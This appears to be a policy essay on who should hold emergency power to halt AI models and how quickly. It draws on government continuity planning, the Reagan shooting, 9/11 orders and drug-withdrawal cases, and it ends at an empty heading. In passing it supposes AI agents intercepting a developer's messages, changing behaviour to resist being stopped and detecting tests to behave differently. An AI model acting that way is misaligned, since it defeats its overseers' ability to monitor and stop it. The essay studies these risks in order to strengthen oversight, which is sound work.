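A four-hour automatic stop helps only if staff can reach someone with the power to extend it before it expires. That person may be asleep, on a flight or just fired. Governments have planned for missing decision-makers since the early Cold War, when a nuclear attack on a capital might have killed most of the people authorized to respond. AI developers and regulators could copy much of that planning with little more than paperwork and practice.

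### The tools of continuity planning

The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) from FEMA, the US disaster agency, sets minimum rules for other federal bodies. Every agency must have an order of succession of at least three positions for its head. The order lists positions rather than names, so it stays correct when somebody resigns. Where possible, the most important departments must include someone who works far from the head and the other successors. The order must also state what triggers a succession and how the staff concerned will be told.

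A successor needs legal power as well as a place on the list, and a written delegation provides that power. The document has to state which powers it covers, any exceptions, when it takes effect, when it ends, and whether the recipient may delegate those powers further. A delegation can also be useful when nobody is absent. For example, an agency head could let a night duty officer order a short halt but keep the power to order longer ones.

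Devolution transfers a whole team's authority and responsibility to trained staff in another region, for all or some of the agency's functions. Because the second team is already in place, the handover can be almost immediate. Moving the original team to an alternate site takes longer. FEMA's sample appointment letter gives staff 12 hours to start work there and warns that they may stay for up to 30 days. Twelve hours is too long to leave a shutdown power unattended in a crisis, so an agency should devolve the power first and then move its own people, which FEMA allows.

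A devolution plan also needs conditions for starting. An active trigger is a leader's decision to start the plan. A passive trigger starts it when leaders are unavailable and events have met the agency's prewritten criteria. Passive triggers matter more for a shutdown authority, because an official who cannot be reached cannot appoint a stand-in. A rule for an AI agency might read: "If the head and first deputy have not answered on two channels within 20 minutes, the second deputy holds the power until one of them takes it back in writing." Requiring the return of power to be in writing prevents two people from each believing that they are in charge.

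Federal agencies plan four communication methods in a fixed order, such as the internet, then a mobile phone, a satellite phone and a radio. FEMA warns that people rarely monitor the third method unless they have arranged to in advance. An AI developer has an extra reason to keep several methods, because agents that have broken into its network might read or block messages sent over it.

Staff should also contact everyone at once. Trying five people in turn for 20 minutes each can take 100 minutes, while calling all five together takes 20. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 it delivered each warning to all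 recipients at once, ahead of other traffic.

Some of the federal requirements may have changed since 2024. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) began a review of all national continuity policies, including a presidential memorandum newer than FEMA's directive.

### The White House after the shooting of President Reagan

On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel at about 2:30 pm. Vice President George Bush was on a plane over Texas without a secure voice link. Senior officials gathered in the White House Situation Room, where the national security adviser, Richard Allen, taped their discussion. He later published extracts with the Hoover Institution (2001).

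The officials had to track two lines of authority. The presidency passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, and only then the secretary of state. Military command passes from the president to the secretary of defense. At about 3:30 pm the White House counsellor, Edwin Meese, telephoned from the hospital and confirmed that the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, held the command authority in Bush's absence.

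The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, nevertheless told his colleagues that "the helm is right here", meaning his own chair. Soon afterwards a spokesman told reporters he could not say who was running the government. Haig hurried to the press room and announced that he was in control and that the Constitution placed him directly after the vice president. The others in the Situation Room knew he was wrong about the Constitution, but Allen recalled that nobody wanted to start a quarrel.

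Haig also told the press that there were no alert measures. But Weinberger had raised the readiness of the armed forces, and bomber crews were moving to their planes to save about four minutes if they had to take off. The two men then argued about whether this counted as an alert. The confusion may have gone further. In the Reagan Library's annotated transcript, *March 30, 1981* (1981), someone asks whether "alert" means level 3 or 4 on the military's five-level scale, and the reply is "Probably Defcon 2", the second-highest level. Allen's published extracts omit that reply, which may be a transcription error, since Weinberger later agreed that the forces were still at level 5, the lowest.

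After Reagan was shot in 1981, White House lawyers were preparing a letter temporarily transferring his powers to Bush, but Reagan was unconscious and couldn't sign it. Anyone who holds a shutdown authority should therefore sign, on taking office, a delegation that states the conditions under which it takes effect.

Bush reached the White House at about 7 pm, four and a half hours after the shooting. Allen judged that the team had worked well despite the arguments, and Haig later told CBS News that the rest of the world had been reassured. They may be right about that afternoon, when no decision depended on settling who was in charge. But similar confusion could delay an AI halt, because a developer that received an order from one cabinet member and heard another say on television that no order existed would have a good excuse to wait.

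### Two orders on 11 September 2001

Twenty years later, hijackers took control of four airliners. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* explains that the procedure for getting military help was designed for a slower kind of hijacking. A controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the news up to a coordinator at the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort. The command centre would seek approval from the defense secretary's office, and the order would then travel down the military's chain of command.

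Controllers in Boston skipped most of these steps. They began trying to contact the military directly at 8:34 am and reached an air defence centre at 8:38. Its commander telephoned his superior, who told him to launch the fighters and said "we'd get permission later". This gave the military nine minutes' notice before the first plane crashed, when following the procedure might have given it none. The military got less notice for each of the other three planes.

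The FAA's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, gave the day's most effective order. New York controllers had closed their own airspace at 9:05, and Sliney's command centre had stopped take-offs nationwide at 9:25. At 9:42 the centre learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney then ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, according to the 9/11 Commission.

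FAA headquarters handled the request for fighters differently. It had known since 9:34 that hijackers had taken United 93. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's command centre whether anyone had called the military, and offered to call themselves. The command centre replied that people well above the controllers had to decide. It raised the question with headquarters again at 9:49, and an official there answered that "everybody just left the room". When United 93 crashed at 10:03, nobody at headquarters had asked the military for help.

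The order allowing fighters to shoot down hijacked planes came later still.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to engage a plane reported 80 miles from Washington |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly passes the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls President George W. Bush, who confirms it |
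| 10:31 | A general has it sent to air defence staff by instant message |
| After 10:31 | The staff do not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York, because they are unsure what the pilots should do with it |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots have the order |
| From 10:42 | Other fighters take off near Washington with permission to shoot, which their commander received through the Secret Service |

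The first two steps probably concerned United 93, which had already crashed. By 10:45 two groups of fighters were circling the capital under different rules. Cheney wrongly believed the first group had permission to shoot. The second group had it, but Cheney and Bush told the 9/11 Commission they had not known those fighters were in the air.

Cheney's own authority was also hard to confirm, a problem that a written delegation would have prevented. Military orders normally go from the president to the defense secretary, and the vice president is not in that chain. Cheney said he was acting on an earlier call with Bush, and Bush remembered it too. But the 9/11 Commission found no record of the call in the incomplete documents from that morning, and a White House official in the room was worried enough to suggest calling the president again.

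The two orders differed in more than who could give them, so comparing them doesn't show that orders work best when one person can give them without asking anybody. Every pilot knows how to land, and a mistaken landing order causes delay, while a mistaken shoot-down kills everyone on board. At about 10:30 officials at the White House heard of another hijacked plane only a few miles away, and Cheney repeated his authorisation. The aircraft was actually a medical helicopter, and the fighter pilots might have fired on it if they had received the order promptly.

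Halting a test of AI agents is much more like landing a plane than shooting one down, which is a reason to let one junior person order it. Any halt order should describe the action in terms engineers already use, such as which jobs to stop and which passwords to cancel. The person who gave the order should treat the halt as unconfirmed until the engineers who carried it out report back directly. Cheney relied on people in the middle of the chain, who did not know that the message had stopped below them.

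### Who should hold the power at a developer

The safety policies of leading AI developers generally set capability thresholds for their models. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that crossing one can require the company to tell internal bodies or the government, strengthen its safeguards, or halt deployment and development. Some thresholds were still vague in September 2025: Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model in its fourth safety level, and xAI had chosen its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. When a threshold is vague, a halt depends on the judgement of whoever makes the final decision.

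The person who can give the order is usually at the top of the company. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 gave final decisions to the chief executive or someone he designated, with advice from an internal safety group, and allowed the board to reverse them. Anthropic's policy that spring relied on the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Either company may have changed its arrangements since. These arrangements suit a planned decision about whether to release a model better than an alarm at 3 am.

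Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff, as well as leaders, should be able to call an emergency pause in a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches humans at all mental tasks. A board of technical experts would also have binding legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of a model's permissions. Staff could formally dissent through a representative who kept their identity secret, and the process would have to resolve the concern rather than just record it.

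The people working directly with a model will usually see a danger first, which is the argument for letting them call a pause. However, they may lack the wider picture. An engineer might stop an alarming-looking test that another team has good reason to run. The proposal draws on interviews with experts, and no developer has tried the full arrangement. A private company would also face commercial pressures that a government project might not.

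Staff with the power to stop an AI system may still decide not to, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the June 2026 alert. A developer could require a second person, from another team, to agree before anyone dismisses a serious alert. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses 30% of real dangers, and their mistakes are independent, both would dismiss only 9%.

The table gives one way to divide the power at a developer and in a government. The time limits are illustrative.

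| Holder | What the holder can order | Who stands in |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Stop any test, training job or group of agents for 4 hours | A second engineer on call in another city |
| Safety officer | Extend an internal halt to 72 hours, or remove a tool from a public model | A deputy, then the head of security |
| Chief executive | Suspend a public model | Any two of five senior staff, including the safety officer |
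| Board | Continue a halt indefinitely, or order one that the chief executive has refused | A committee of five directors, any two of whom can act |
| Agency head | Order a developer to halt a model | Three deputies in a fixed order, one of them outside the capital |

The safety officer should not need the chief executive's permission to order a halt, because the chief executive answers for the revenue it would cost. For the same reason, the company should treat a chief executive who refuses to decide within a set time as unavailable. Otherwise, the stand-ins would have no power when the company most needs them.

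A full board is too slow for the first day. Directors usually have other jobs, and some will want a briefing before they vote. A committee that has already agreed on how to meet by telephone can act much sooner. It also needs the engineers to agree to the plan beforehand, or it could lose their support, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

### Who should hold the power in a government

Bills before the US Congress would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security or the Commerce Secretary. A cabinet member has public standing and answers to the president and Congress, which is valuable when an order affects millions of people. But cabinet members travel often, have large departments to run, and may know little about AI. If only the secretary can sign, the order may be delayed for hours while staff who understand the danger try to reach them.

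Some lawmakers may still want to give such a serious power to only one person. US drug law, for example, lets only the health secretary suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard. The secretary cannot delegate this power, so if the secretary is absent, only a successor can use it. The Vacancies Reform Act limits who may act in a post that requires Senate confirmation, and for how long. An agency's lawyers should therefore approve the list of successors before a crisis, so that a developer cannot dispute whether the person who signed the order had the authority to do so.

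It would be safer to divide the power by severity. A duty officer could order a short halt to tests or training under a written delegation, while suspending a public model would require an order from the secretary or a listed successor. A devolution team in another city should be able to do both. To use these powers, the team would need the same access to incident reports as the main office, its own signing keys, and its own contacts at each developer.

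An AI catastrophe could also leave state governments without leaders or unable to function. Thirty-five state constitutions contain a version of a continuity clause that the federal government promoted at the height of the Cold War. The clauses give legislatures special powers to keep government running in an emergency. Legislatures have rarely used these powers, and courts have not settled which events trigger them or how far they extend.

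A clause written with a foreign attack in mind might not cover an AI catastrophe. If a company's agents accidentally disabled a state's power grid and communications, the damage would be enormous, but no enemy would have attacked. Whether the clause applies has mattered more since the Covid-19 pandemic, after which many states restricted their governors' emergency powers and gave legislatures a larger role. A legislature could remove the doubt now by amending its clause to cover a catastrophe from any cause. Even then, the clause would only help keep the state government working, so a state that wants to halt a model needs a separate law.

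### How many people should have to agree

An order of succession gives the power to one person at a time. A quorum rule gives it to a group and lets any sufficient number of them act. Suppose five people hold the power, and staff have an 80% chance of reaching each of them within an hour. If the chances are independent, the probability of reaching nobody is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. The probability of reaching exactly one is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0064. The probability of finding at least two is therefore:

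1 − 0.0003 − 0.0064 ≈ 0.993

If the law instead names three people and requires all of them to agree, the probability of reaching all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Nearly half the time, the rule would prevent a halt within the hour, before anyone had discussed the evidence, even though it may look only slightly stricter than requiring two out of five.

More holders also mean more people who could make a mistake. Suppose each of the five has a 2% chance of wrongly ordering a halt during a false alarm. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If two must agree, it falls to about 0.4%.

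The independence assumption is too optimistic, because one event, such as an attack on the messaging system they all use, could make all five unavailable. The third column adds a 5% chance of such an event.

| Rule | Enough people within an hour | With a 5% chance of losing all five | Wrongful halt on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 95% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five | 99.3% | 94% | 0.4% |
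| Any three of five | 94% | 89% | 0.008% |
| Three named people, all required | 51% | 49% | 0.0008% |

Requiring two of the five holders to agree, instead of one, prevents 24 out of 25 wrongful halts and lowers availability by less than one percentage point. Requiring three lowers availability by about five more points to reduce a risk that is already small. Two out of five is therefore a good starting point for suspending a public model. Its main weakness is key theft. A thief with a 5% chance of stealing each holder's signing key has about a 2.3% chance of getting the two keys needed, compared with 0.12% if three are required.

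The 5% event accounts for more failures of the two-of-five rule than all other causes of absence combined. Adding a sixth or seventh person in the same building would barely help. If two of the five instead work in another city and use different communications, the event doesn't affect them, and staff still have a 64% chance of reaching both. That raises the overall chance of reaching at least two people from 94% to nearly 98%.

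Two people who are reached may still disagree. If the evidence is unclear and each person reached has a 50% chance of supporting a necessary halt, the probability of getting two votes within the hour falls to about 66%. Holders can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on which example cases would justify a halt.

The holders may also make the same mistake, because they will probably all read the same report. If there is a 1% chance that a misleading report convinces everyone, the two-of-five rule produces a wrongful halt about 1.4% of the time, more than three times the figure in the table. At least one holder should therefore be able to question the engineers directly instead of relying on the report.

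### Whether stopping should be easier than restarting

Many designers would let one person stop a model but require several to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually wastes time and money, while a mistaken restart could let a dangerous model do something that nobody can undo. A restart can also wait for better evidence than people had at the time of the stop, so it is reasonable to ask more people to review it.

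Requiring three of the five people to vote for a restart also settles disagreements, because no one can reverse another's stop order alone. If any one of them could both stop and restart the model, two who disagreed could switch it on and off repeatedly.

But the easier it is to stop a model, the more the outcome depends on the most nervous person who can stop it. If any one of five people can stop the model, and each has a 2% chance of overreacting to a false alarm, a false alarm will cause a wrongful halt 9.6% of the time. With twenty such people, it's about 33%. A large developer could easily have twenty engineers with access to the stop control, although usually only those on duty would see the alarm.

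A wrongful halt can also injure people if hospitals or network defenders depend on the model, and a slow restart prolongs the harm. A difficult restart may also discourage necessary stops, because an engineer who knows that halting a test for an hour will lead to a week of meetings has a reason to dismiss the alert.

The case for making stopping easier than restarting is therefore strongest in tests, training and internal use, where a false halt does little damage. One engineer should be able to stop the work for four hours. If the cause turns out to be harmless, that engineer and a colleague from another team should be able to restart the work the same night. Once the safety officer has extended the halt, restarting should require approval from three of the five senior staff.

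For a public model that people depend on, two holders should have to agree to a full suspension, and two should be able to replace the suspension with a restricted service. A single duty officer could still slow the model or remove one of its tools while staff look for the second holder.

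## Deciding before the evidence is complete, with evidence from medicine withdrawals

Two people who must agree to suspend a public AI model may have only one report to go on, and the developer may dispute it. Medicine regulators are used to deciding on incomplete evidence. They sometimes stop a drug or vaccine after a few suspected injuries, before anyone has proved the cause and while other patients still need it.

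### How regulators stop a medicine

Companies themselves withdraw most of the medicines that leave the market for safety reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most control over a product before approval, because it decides who may take the product and can reject the application. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that this control changes markedly after approval.

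| Power | Who uses it | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or withdrawal | The company | The company decides |
| Request to stop selling | The FDA | Yes |
| Clinical hold on a trial | The FDA | No, but it does not stop sales of an approved product |
| Licence suspension, for vaccines and other biological products | The FDA commissioner or a delegate | No |
| "Imminent hazard" suspension, for drugs | The US health secretary | No, but the company gets a quick hearing afterwards |
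| Urgent provisional suspension in the EU | A national government, within its own territory | No |

A European government that suspends a medicine urgently must give its reasons to the other member states, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency by the next working day. The suspension lasts until the EU reaches a final decision. This procedure is the closest equivalent in medicines regulation to a provisional order against an AI model, because one country can act immediately and the others then check its reasons.

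The FDA has few options between asking a company to act and fully suspending a drug. In February 2026 a judge ordered the government to explain whether the agency could restrict a drug immediately if it found a problem during a review. Government lawyers answered in FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) that the agency could issue no interim orders apart from the secretary's suspension power. If a company resists a change to a drug's label, the process can take about 90 days. New limits on prescribing can take 300 days, although the FDA may move faster. The lawyers acknowledged that the agency often relies on public warnings and voluntary withdrawals instead.

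### The power that only the health secretary can use

FDA's *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs* (2023) gives the commissioner most of the health secretary's powers over drugs and generally allows the commissioner to delegate them. But only the secretary or an acting secretary can use the imminent hazard power, according to the Social Security Administration's copy of the statute, *P.L. 75–717* (1938).

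A secretary first used the power in 1977, to suspend the diabetes drug phenformin, which could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood. An FDA advisory committee had unanimously recommended removing it in October 1976. A consumer group petitioned the secretary on 22 April 1977, and he issued the suspension on 25 July, 94 days later. He allowed another 90 days for general sales to end, so patients could change treatment safely, and arranged limited supplies for the few who still needed the drug.

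FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month. At that rate, between about 12 and 185 people died while the petition was pending. Doctors and patients who wanted to keep the drug argued that a hazard known for so long could not be imminent. Corcoran, the federal judge who heard their case, rejected this argument in *Memorandum and Order*, holding that the law did not require a crisis and that the secretary could act even though respectable scientists disagreed about the risk.

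Phenformin is usually described as the only drug a secretary has ever stopped this way. Margaret Heckler, health secretary from 1983 to 1985, declined to use the power against two anti-inflammatory drugs. The FDA's best estimate for them was 16 deaths per million users, compared with 60 to 1,000 per million for phenformin, according to Pink Sheet's *PHENYLBUTAZONEOXYPHENBUTAZONE LABELING REVISIONS REQUESTED BY HECKLER*.

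The power may be useful even though it is rarely used, since companies may withdraw drugs voluntarily because they know the secretary could force them to. Rare use could also mean that staff who see a danger hesitate to take it to a cabinet member, or that secretaries are reluctant to use such a drastic measure. Either way, the one clear example took three months, which is far too slow for an AI crisis. If lawmakers give one person the sole power to suspend a public model, they should also let officials below that person order a short, binding halt. Otherwise those officials can only make requests while they wait for a decision.

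The secretary also depends on advisers who may be new to their jobs. In 1977 the FDA commissioner sent the secretary two analyses of phenformin before the secretary acted. More recently, the agency's commissioner resigned in May 2026, and the acting replacement's resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). A successor has full legal authority on the first day but may know very little about the case.

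### Stopping after a handful of cases

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare type of blood clot combined with a low platelet count, and one had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the known rate was less than one case per million. But the combination was very unusual, and European regulators had already linked something similar to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in much the same way. Doctors also needed to know quickly, because a common treatment for clots could make these patients worse.

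After ten days, the agencies judged that the benefits still outweighed the risk and resumed vaccination with a warning. By then they knew of 15 cases in about 8 million doses, or nearly two per million, all in women. The known rate had roughly doubled because officials and doctors were looking for cases. A year later, with more cases and deaths on record, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another one.

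The pause harmed public confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. In YouGov polling for The Economist, the share of Americans who thought it safe fell from 52% to 37% within days, with no similar fall for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The effect on vaccination is harder to judge. Daily vaccinations in the US started falling in mid-April, but by then many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had their doses. The pause did less harm than it might have because Johnson & Johnson supplied less than 5% of US doses and people could take another vaccine instead. Halting an AI model would also do less harm if its users could switch to another model that day.

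Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, had fewer good substitutes. Its makers withdrew it on 28 February 2005, three months after its US approval, because two patients had developed a rare brain infection and one had died. Investigators soon found a third case, also fatal. They then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found no others, which put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment. With so few cases, the true risk could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

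Two cases were enough to justify stopping natalizumab, but far too few to decide whether it should stay off the market. The FDA allowed it back on 5 June 2006, only for registered patients and generally not alongside other drugs that affect the immune system. The drug was no safer than when it was stopped 15 months earlier, but doctors could now describe the risk to patients and watch for early symptoms, and many patients preferred that risk to worsening disease.

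### When a company refuses a request

On 18 July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Three people had died, apparently of liver failure, after receiving Elevidys or an experimental treatment that used the same carrier virus. Sarepta refused. The same day, the FDA placed clinical holds on Sarepta's trials for a related disease, which it could do without the company's consent.

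Sarepta and the FDA disagreed about which patients the deaths showed to be at risk. Sarepta had already paused shipments in June for patients who could not walk. Sarepta (2025) argued that there was no new safety information for patients who could walk, and that the third death involved a different disease, dose and manufacturing process. It also complained that it heard about the request from the media before the FDA contacted it. AI officials could face a similar argument if one version of a model behaved dangerously and the developer insisted that another version was safe.

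Sarepta gave in three days later, announcing on 21 July that it would pause all US shipments of Elevidys from the end of the next day (Sarepta, 2025). BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* attributes the decision to the company's need for a good relationship with the regulator. The FDA's request also carried an implied threat, because gene therapies are biological products and the agency could have suspended Elevidys's licence.

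On 28 July the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, after concluding that the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that shipments had restarted by 30 July. But the boy's death was not one of the three behind the original request. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* calls the change a "head-scratcher" because the agency did not address those three. In November the FDA approved its most prominent kind of warning for Elevidys and limited the treatment to patients who can walk. Sarepta had made the same distinction between patients in July, which suggests that a halt only for those who cannot walk would have been enough.

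### Suspending a vaccine on four new reports

A month after the Elevidys dispute, the FDA suspended the licence for Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, and some recipients had become seriously ill with symptoms like those of the disease.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The European Medicines Agency recommends temporarily limiting the vaccine to people aged 12 to 64 |
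| 9 May | US agencies recommend a pause for people aged 60 and over |
| 11 July | The European agency announces the end of its temporary restriction |
| 6 August | The FDA lifts its pause and approves stronger warnings |
| 15 August | FDA staff find four more serious reports, all from abroad |
| 21 August | The FDA asks the maker, Valneva, to stop distribution, and Valneva does not agree |
| 22 August | The FDA suspends the licence by telephone and letter |

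The letter (FDA, 2025) times the suspension at 1:35 pm and warns that shipping the vaccine could be a crime. Vinayak Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, could sign it because the commissioner had delegated the power to that post. He needed only "reasonable grounds" to believe that the vaccine was unsafe and a danger to health. *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the FDA has rarely suspended products and that companies may challenge such orders in court.

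In his memo on the decision, Prasad, in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, gave most weight to one of the four new reports. A 55-year-old man had developed symptoms resembling meningitis or encephalitis, although he was recovering. He was the seventh person under 65 with a serious reaction, which suggested that warning older people would not be enough. In total, the FDA knew of 32 serious cases, including three deaths, and thought the vaccine had almost certainly caused one of the deaths. Doctors had given about 51,000 doses. (The memo prints a total of 53,394, but its figures by region and by age each add up to 51,394.)

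Even with these counts, the result depended on which rate of harm the FDA used. Its comparison of benefits and risks assumed 485 serious reactions per 100,000 doses in people aged 12 to 64. The vaccine would prevent only 41 hospital stays per 100,000 people on a six-month trip to an outbreak area, so it appeared to do much more harm than good. But seven reports in 32,949 doses is only 21 per 100,000, and at that rate the vaccine would look worthwhile for the same trip. Prasad pointed out that reporting systems usually miss cases, and that the comparison assumed the vaccine was 97% effective, which no study had directly shown. His decision may have been right, but someone using the lower rate could reasonably have disagreed.

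A different official was also in charge by then. George Tidmarsh was the centre's acting director on 4 August, when staff briefed him on the new warnings, but Prasad signed the suspension 18 days later. It is impossible to tell how much the four reports and the new decision-maker each contributed to the change. Delegation made the order fast but gave one person's judgement a great deal of weight. Valneva gave up the licence in January 2026, according to the documents the FDA lists for the vaccine.

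### When a halt is worth its cost

In the phenformin case, the secretary considered how severe and how likely the harm was, what would happen to patients who lost the drug, whether the ordinary process would end in withdrawal anyway, and whether a milder measure would work. Most of these considerations fit into a simple rule for AI. An official should order a halt when the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the harm the halt would then prevent, is greater than the cost of the halt:

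probability × preventable harm > cost of the halt

Dividing the cost by the preventable harm gives the lowest probability that justifies a halt. Suppose a three-day halt would cost $150 million in lost business and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the danger is real:

$150 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.0075 = 0.75%

If the halt would prevent only half of the damage, perhaps because thieves already have a copy of the model, the threshold doubles from 0.75% to 1.5%. The official does not need to believe the danger is likely before ordering a halt. In the earlier example of a detector that is 99% accurate, only 9% of alarms were real, but that is still twelve times the original threshold.

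The halt can also hurt people, for example by taking a tool away from hospitals or network defenders. If that harm amounts to $250 million, the total cost rises to $400 million and the threshold to 2%. Delay also raises the threshold. If the $20 billion of damage would build up evenly over five days, as assumed in the table, each day's delay leaves $4 billion less to prevent.

| Halt begins | Damage still preventable | Threshold with lost business only | With $250 million of added harm | With added harm, if the halt prevents only half the damage |
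|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $20 billion | 0.75% | 2% | 4% |
| After 1 day | $16 billion | 0.94% | 2.5% | 5% |
| After 2 days | $12 billion | 1.25% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| After 4 days | $4 billion | 3.75% | 10% | 20% |

If the danger has a 5% chance of being real, each day of waiting costs an average of $200 million in damage that a halt could have prevented, more than the $150 million of business lost in an entire three-day halt. The rising thresholds are therefore not a reason to wait. Waiting makes sense only if the extra day is likely to produce evidence that would change the decision and the halt would be harmful enough to be worth avoiding.

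The calculation also assumes that engineers use the three days to remove the danger. If the model restarts unchanged, the halt may only have postponed the damage. An official should ask what the engineers will do during the halt, and count only the harm this work is likely to prevent.

A more serious objection is that a large enough disaster can justify almost any halt. If someone claims that a model could cause $2 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.0075%, and a rumour might seem sufficient. Nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.0075% from one of 0.1%, so the official would be deciding on the size of the claimed damage. It is safer to require some concrete evidence before using the formula, however bad the imagined outcome is. The formula is most useful for finding out what people disagree about. Officials with different costs in mind may argue about the evidence without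 realising that they disagree about the costs. Once they accept the same threshold, such as 2%, they can discuss the evidence.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

In April 2021 officials knew how many people had received the vaccine, how many had developed clots and roughly how rare such clots normally were, so they could calculate a rate and see it change. Drug regulators also have data from trials before a product reaches the public. An AI official may have one disputed demonstration, as with the Fable 5 jailbreak, and no figure comparable to the number of doses. Counting conversations doesn't provide one, because even a million harmless conversations are little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

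Harm from a medicine also usually grows with the number of people who take it, but an AI model could do most of its damage in a single attack. Authorities may therefore be unable to wait for a second or third case. Attackers can share a method that works, and AI agents can change their behaviour once someone tries to stop them.

In one respect AI evidence is easier to get. Doctors cannot ethically give a patient a suspect drug just to see whether the injury happens again, but engineers can often repeat a demonstration on an isolated copy of a model within hours. Suppose an official starts with a 5% estimate that a reported danger is real. An independent team has an 80% chance of reproducing a real danger, and a 5% chance of mistakenly confirming a false one. In 1,000 such cases:

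- 50 dangers are real, and the team reproduces 40 of them and misses 10.
- 950 are false, and the team mistakenly confirms about 48 and clears about 902.

If the team reproduces the behaviour, the probability that the danger is real rises to 40 ÷ 88, or about 45%. If the team does not reproduce it, the probability falls to 10 ÷ 912, or about 1.1%. A 1.1% probability would no longer justify another three-day halt at the 2% threshold, but it would at the 0.75% threshold.

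Failing to reproduce a danger is less reassuring if the model may behave differently when it detects a test. If the team has only a 30% chance of reproducing a real danger, a failure lowers the probability that the danger is real from 5% to just 3.7%. Investigators who suspect the model is detecting their tests should rely more on logs of what it did before the investigation began.

### What evidence should suffice on day one, day three and day seven

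Continuing a halt should require more evidence as time passes, because investigators have had longer to find it. A lack of confirmation means little after three hours, but after three days of serious work it is a reason to doubt the original report. A longer halt also does more harm, because customers use up their backups and postponed work becomes urgent.

These standards are for suspending a public model. The day-three and day-seven tests apply to continuing the halt.

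| Time | Evidence that should suffice | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | A first-hand report from an identifiable person, with logs or a demonstration that a second engineer has examined, and a plausible route to serious harm that the halt would block | Slow the model or remove a tool while the investigation continues |
| Day three | Someone independent of the original source has reproduced the behaviour or confirmed it from records, and has checked whether other available models can already do the same | Narrow the halt to the part still in doubt, or lift it |
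| Day seven | A written estimate of the probability, the preventable harm and the cost of continuing, including the best evidence against the halt and the reasons why milder measures would not work | Lift the halt, with monitoring for the original problem |

The first-day standard is deliberately low. The official can decide it has been met without knowing why the model behaved as it did or how often it would do so again, just as two infections were enough to withdraw natalizumab. But unless sharing the evidence would help an attacker, the developer should see it the same day, because its engineers may be able to explain an alarming log in minutes.

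The comparison with other models on day three matters mainly when the danger is misuse. If attackers can get the same help from a model that remains available, suspending one model prevents little of the harm, so justifying the halt requires a higher probability of harm. The comparison matters much less if the model itself is acting against its operators, because other models' abilities do not make that behaviour safer.

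On day seven, the person writing the estimate should give a range instead of a single number. If the estimated probability is 1% to 10% and the threshold is 2%, the official can see that the decision is close and ask which test would narrow the range. A range of 10% to 40% would justify continuing even if the experts disagreed about the exact figure.

A developer should not be able to end a halt by withholding evidence. If it refuses investigators access to logs or to a copy of the model, the day-three deadline should be extended by the length of the refusal. A government agency could also prolong a halt by keeping its evidence secret, so an independent evaluator with the right security clearance should examine that evidence by day three. If the agency will not allow this, the halt should end.

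An internal test can stay halted on weaker evidence, because few people outside the company depend on it. When an attack is still in progress, investigators do not need to reproduce behaviour that is visibly damaging someone's computers. They should spend the first three days finding every running copy of the AI instead.

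## Giving the order legal force within hours

An official needs a law to act under before ordering a model suspended, however strong the evidence. If the developer agrees to stop when asked, the legal basis hardly matters on the first day. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, stopped their own problems in July 2026. The legal basis matters if the developer refuses, or if a cloud provider wants to know whether it may cut off a paying customer.

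US officials currently have to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. The EU has a power written for AI models, but its usual procedure is slow, and China relies on general emergency law. Two bills in Congress would create a dedicated US power, but they differ in almost every way that matters in a crisis lasting days.

### The export letter of June 2026

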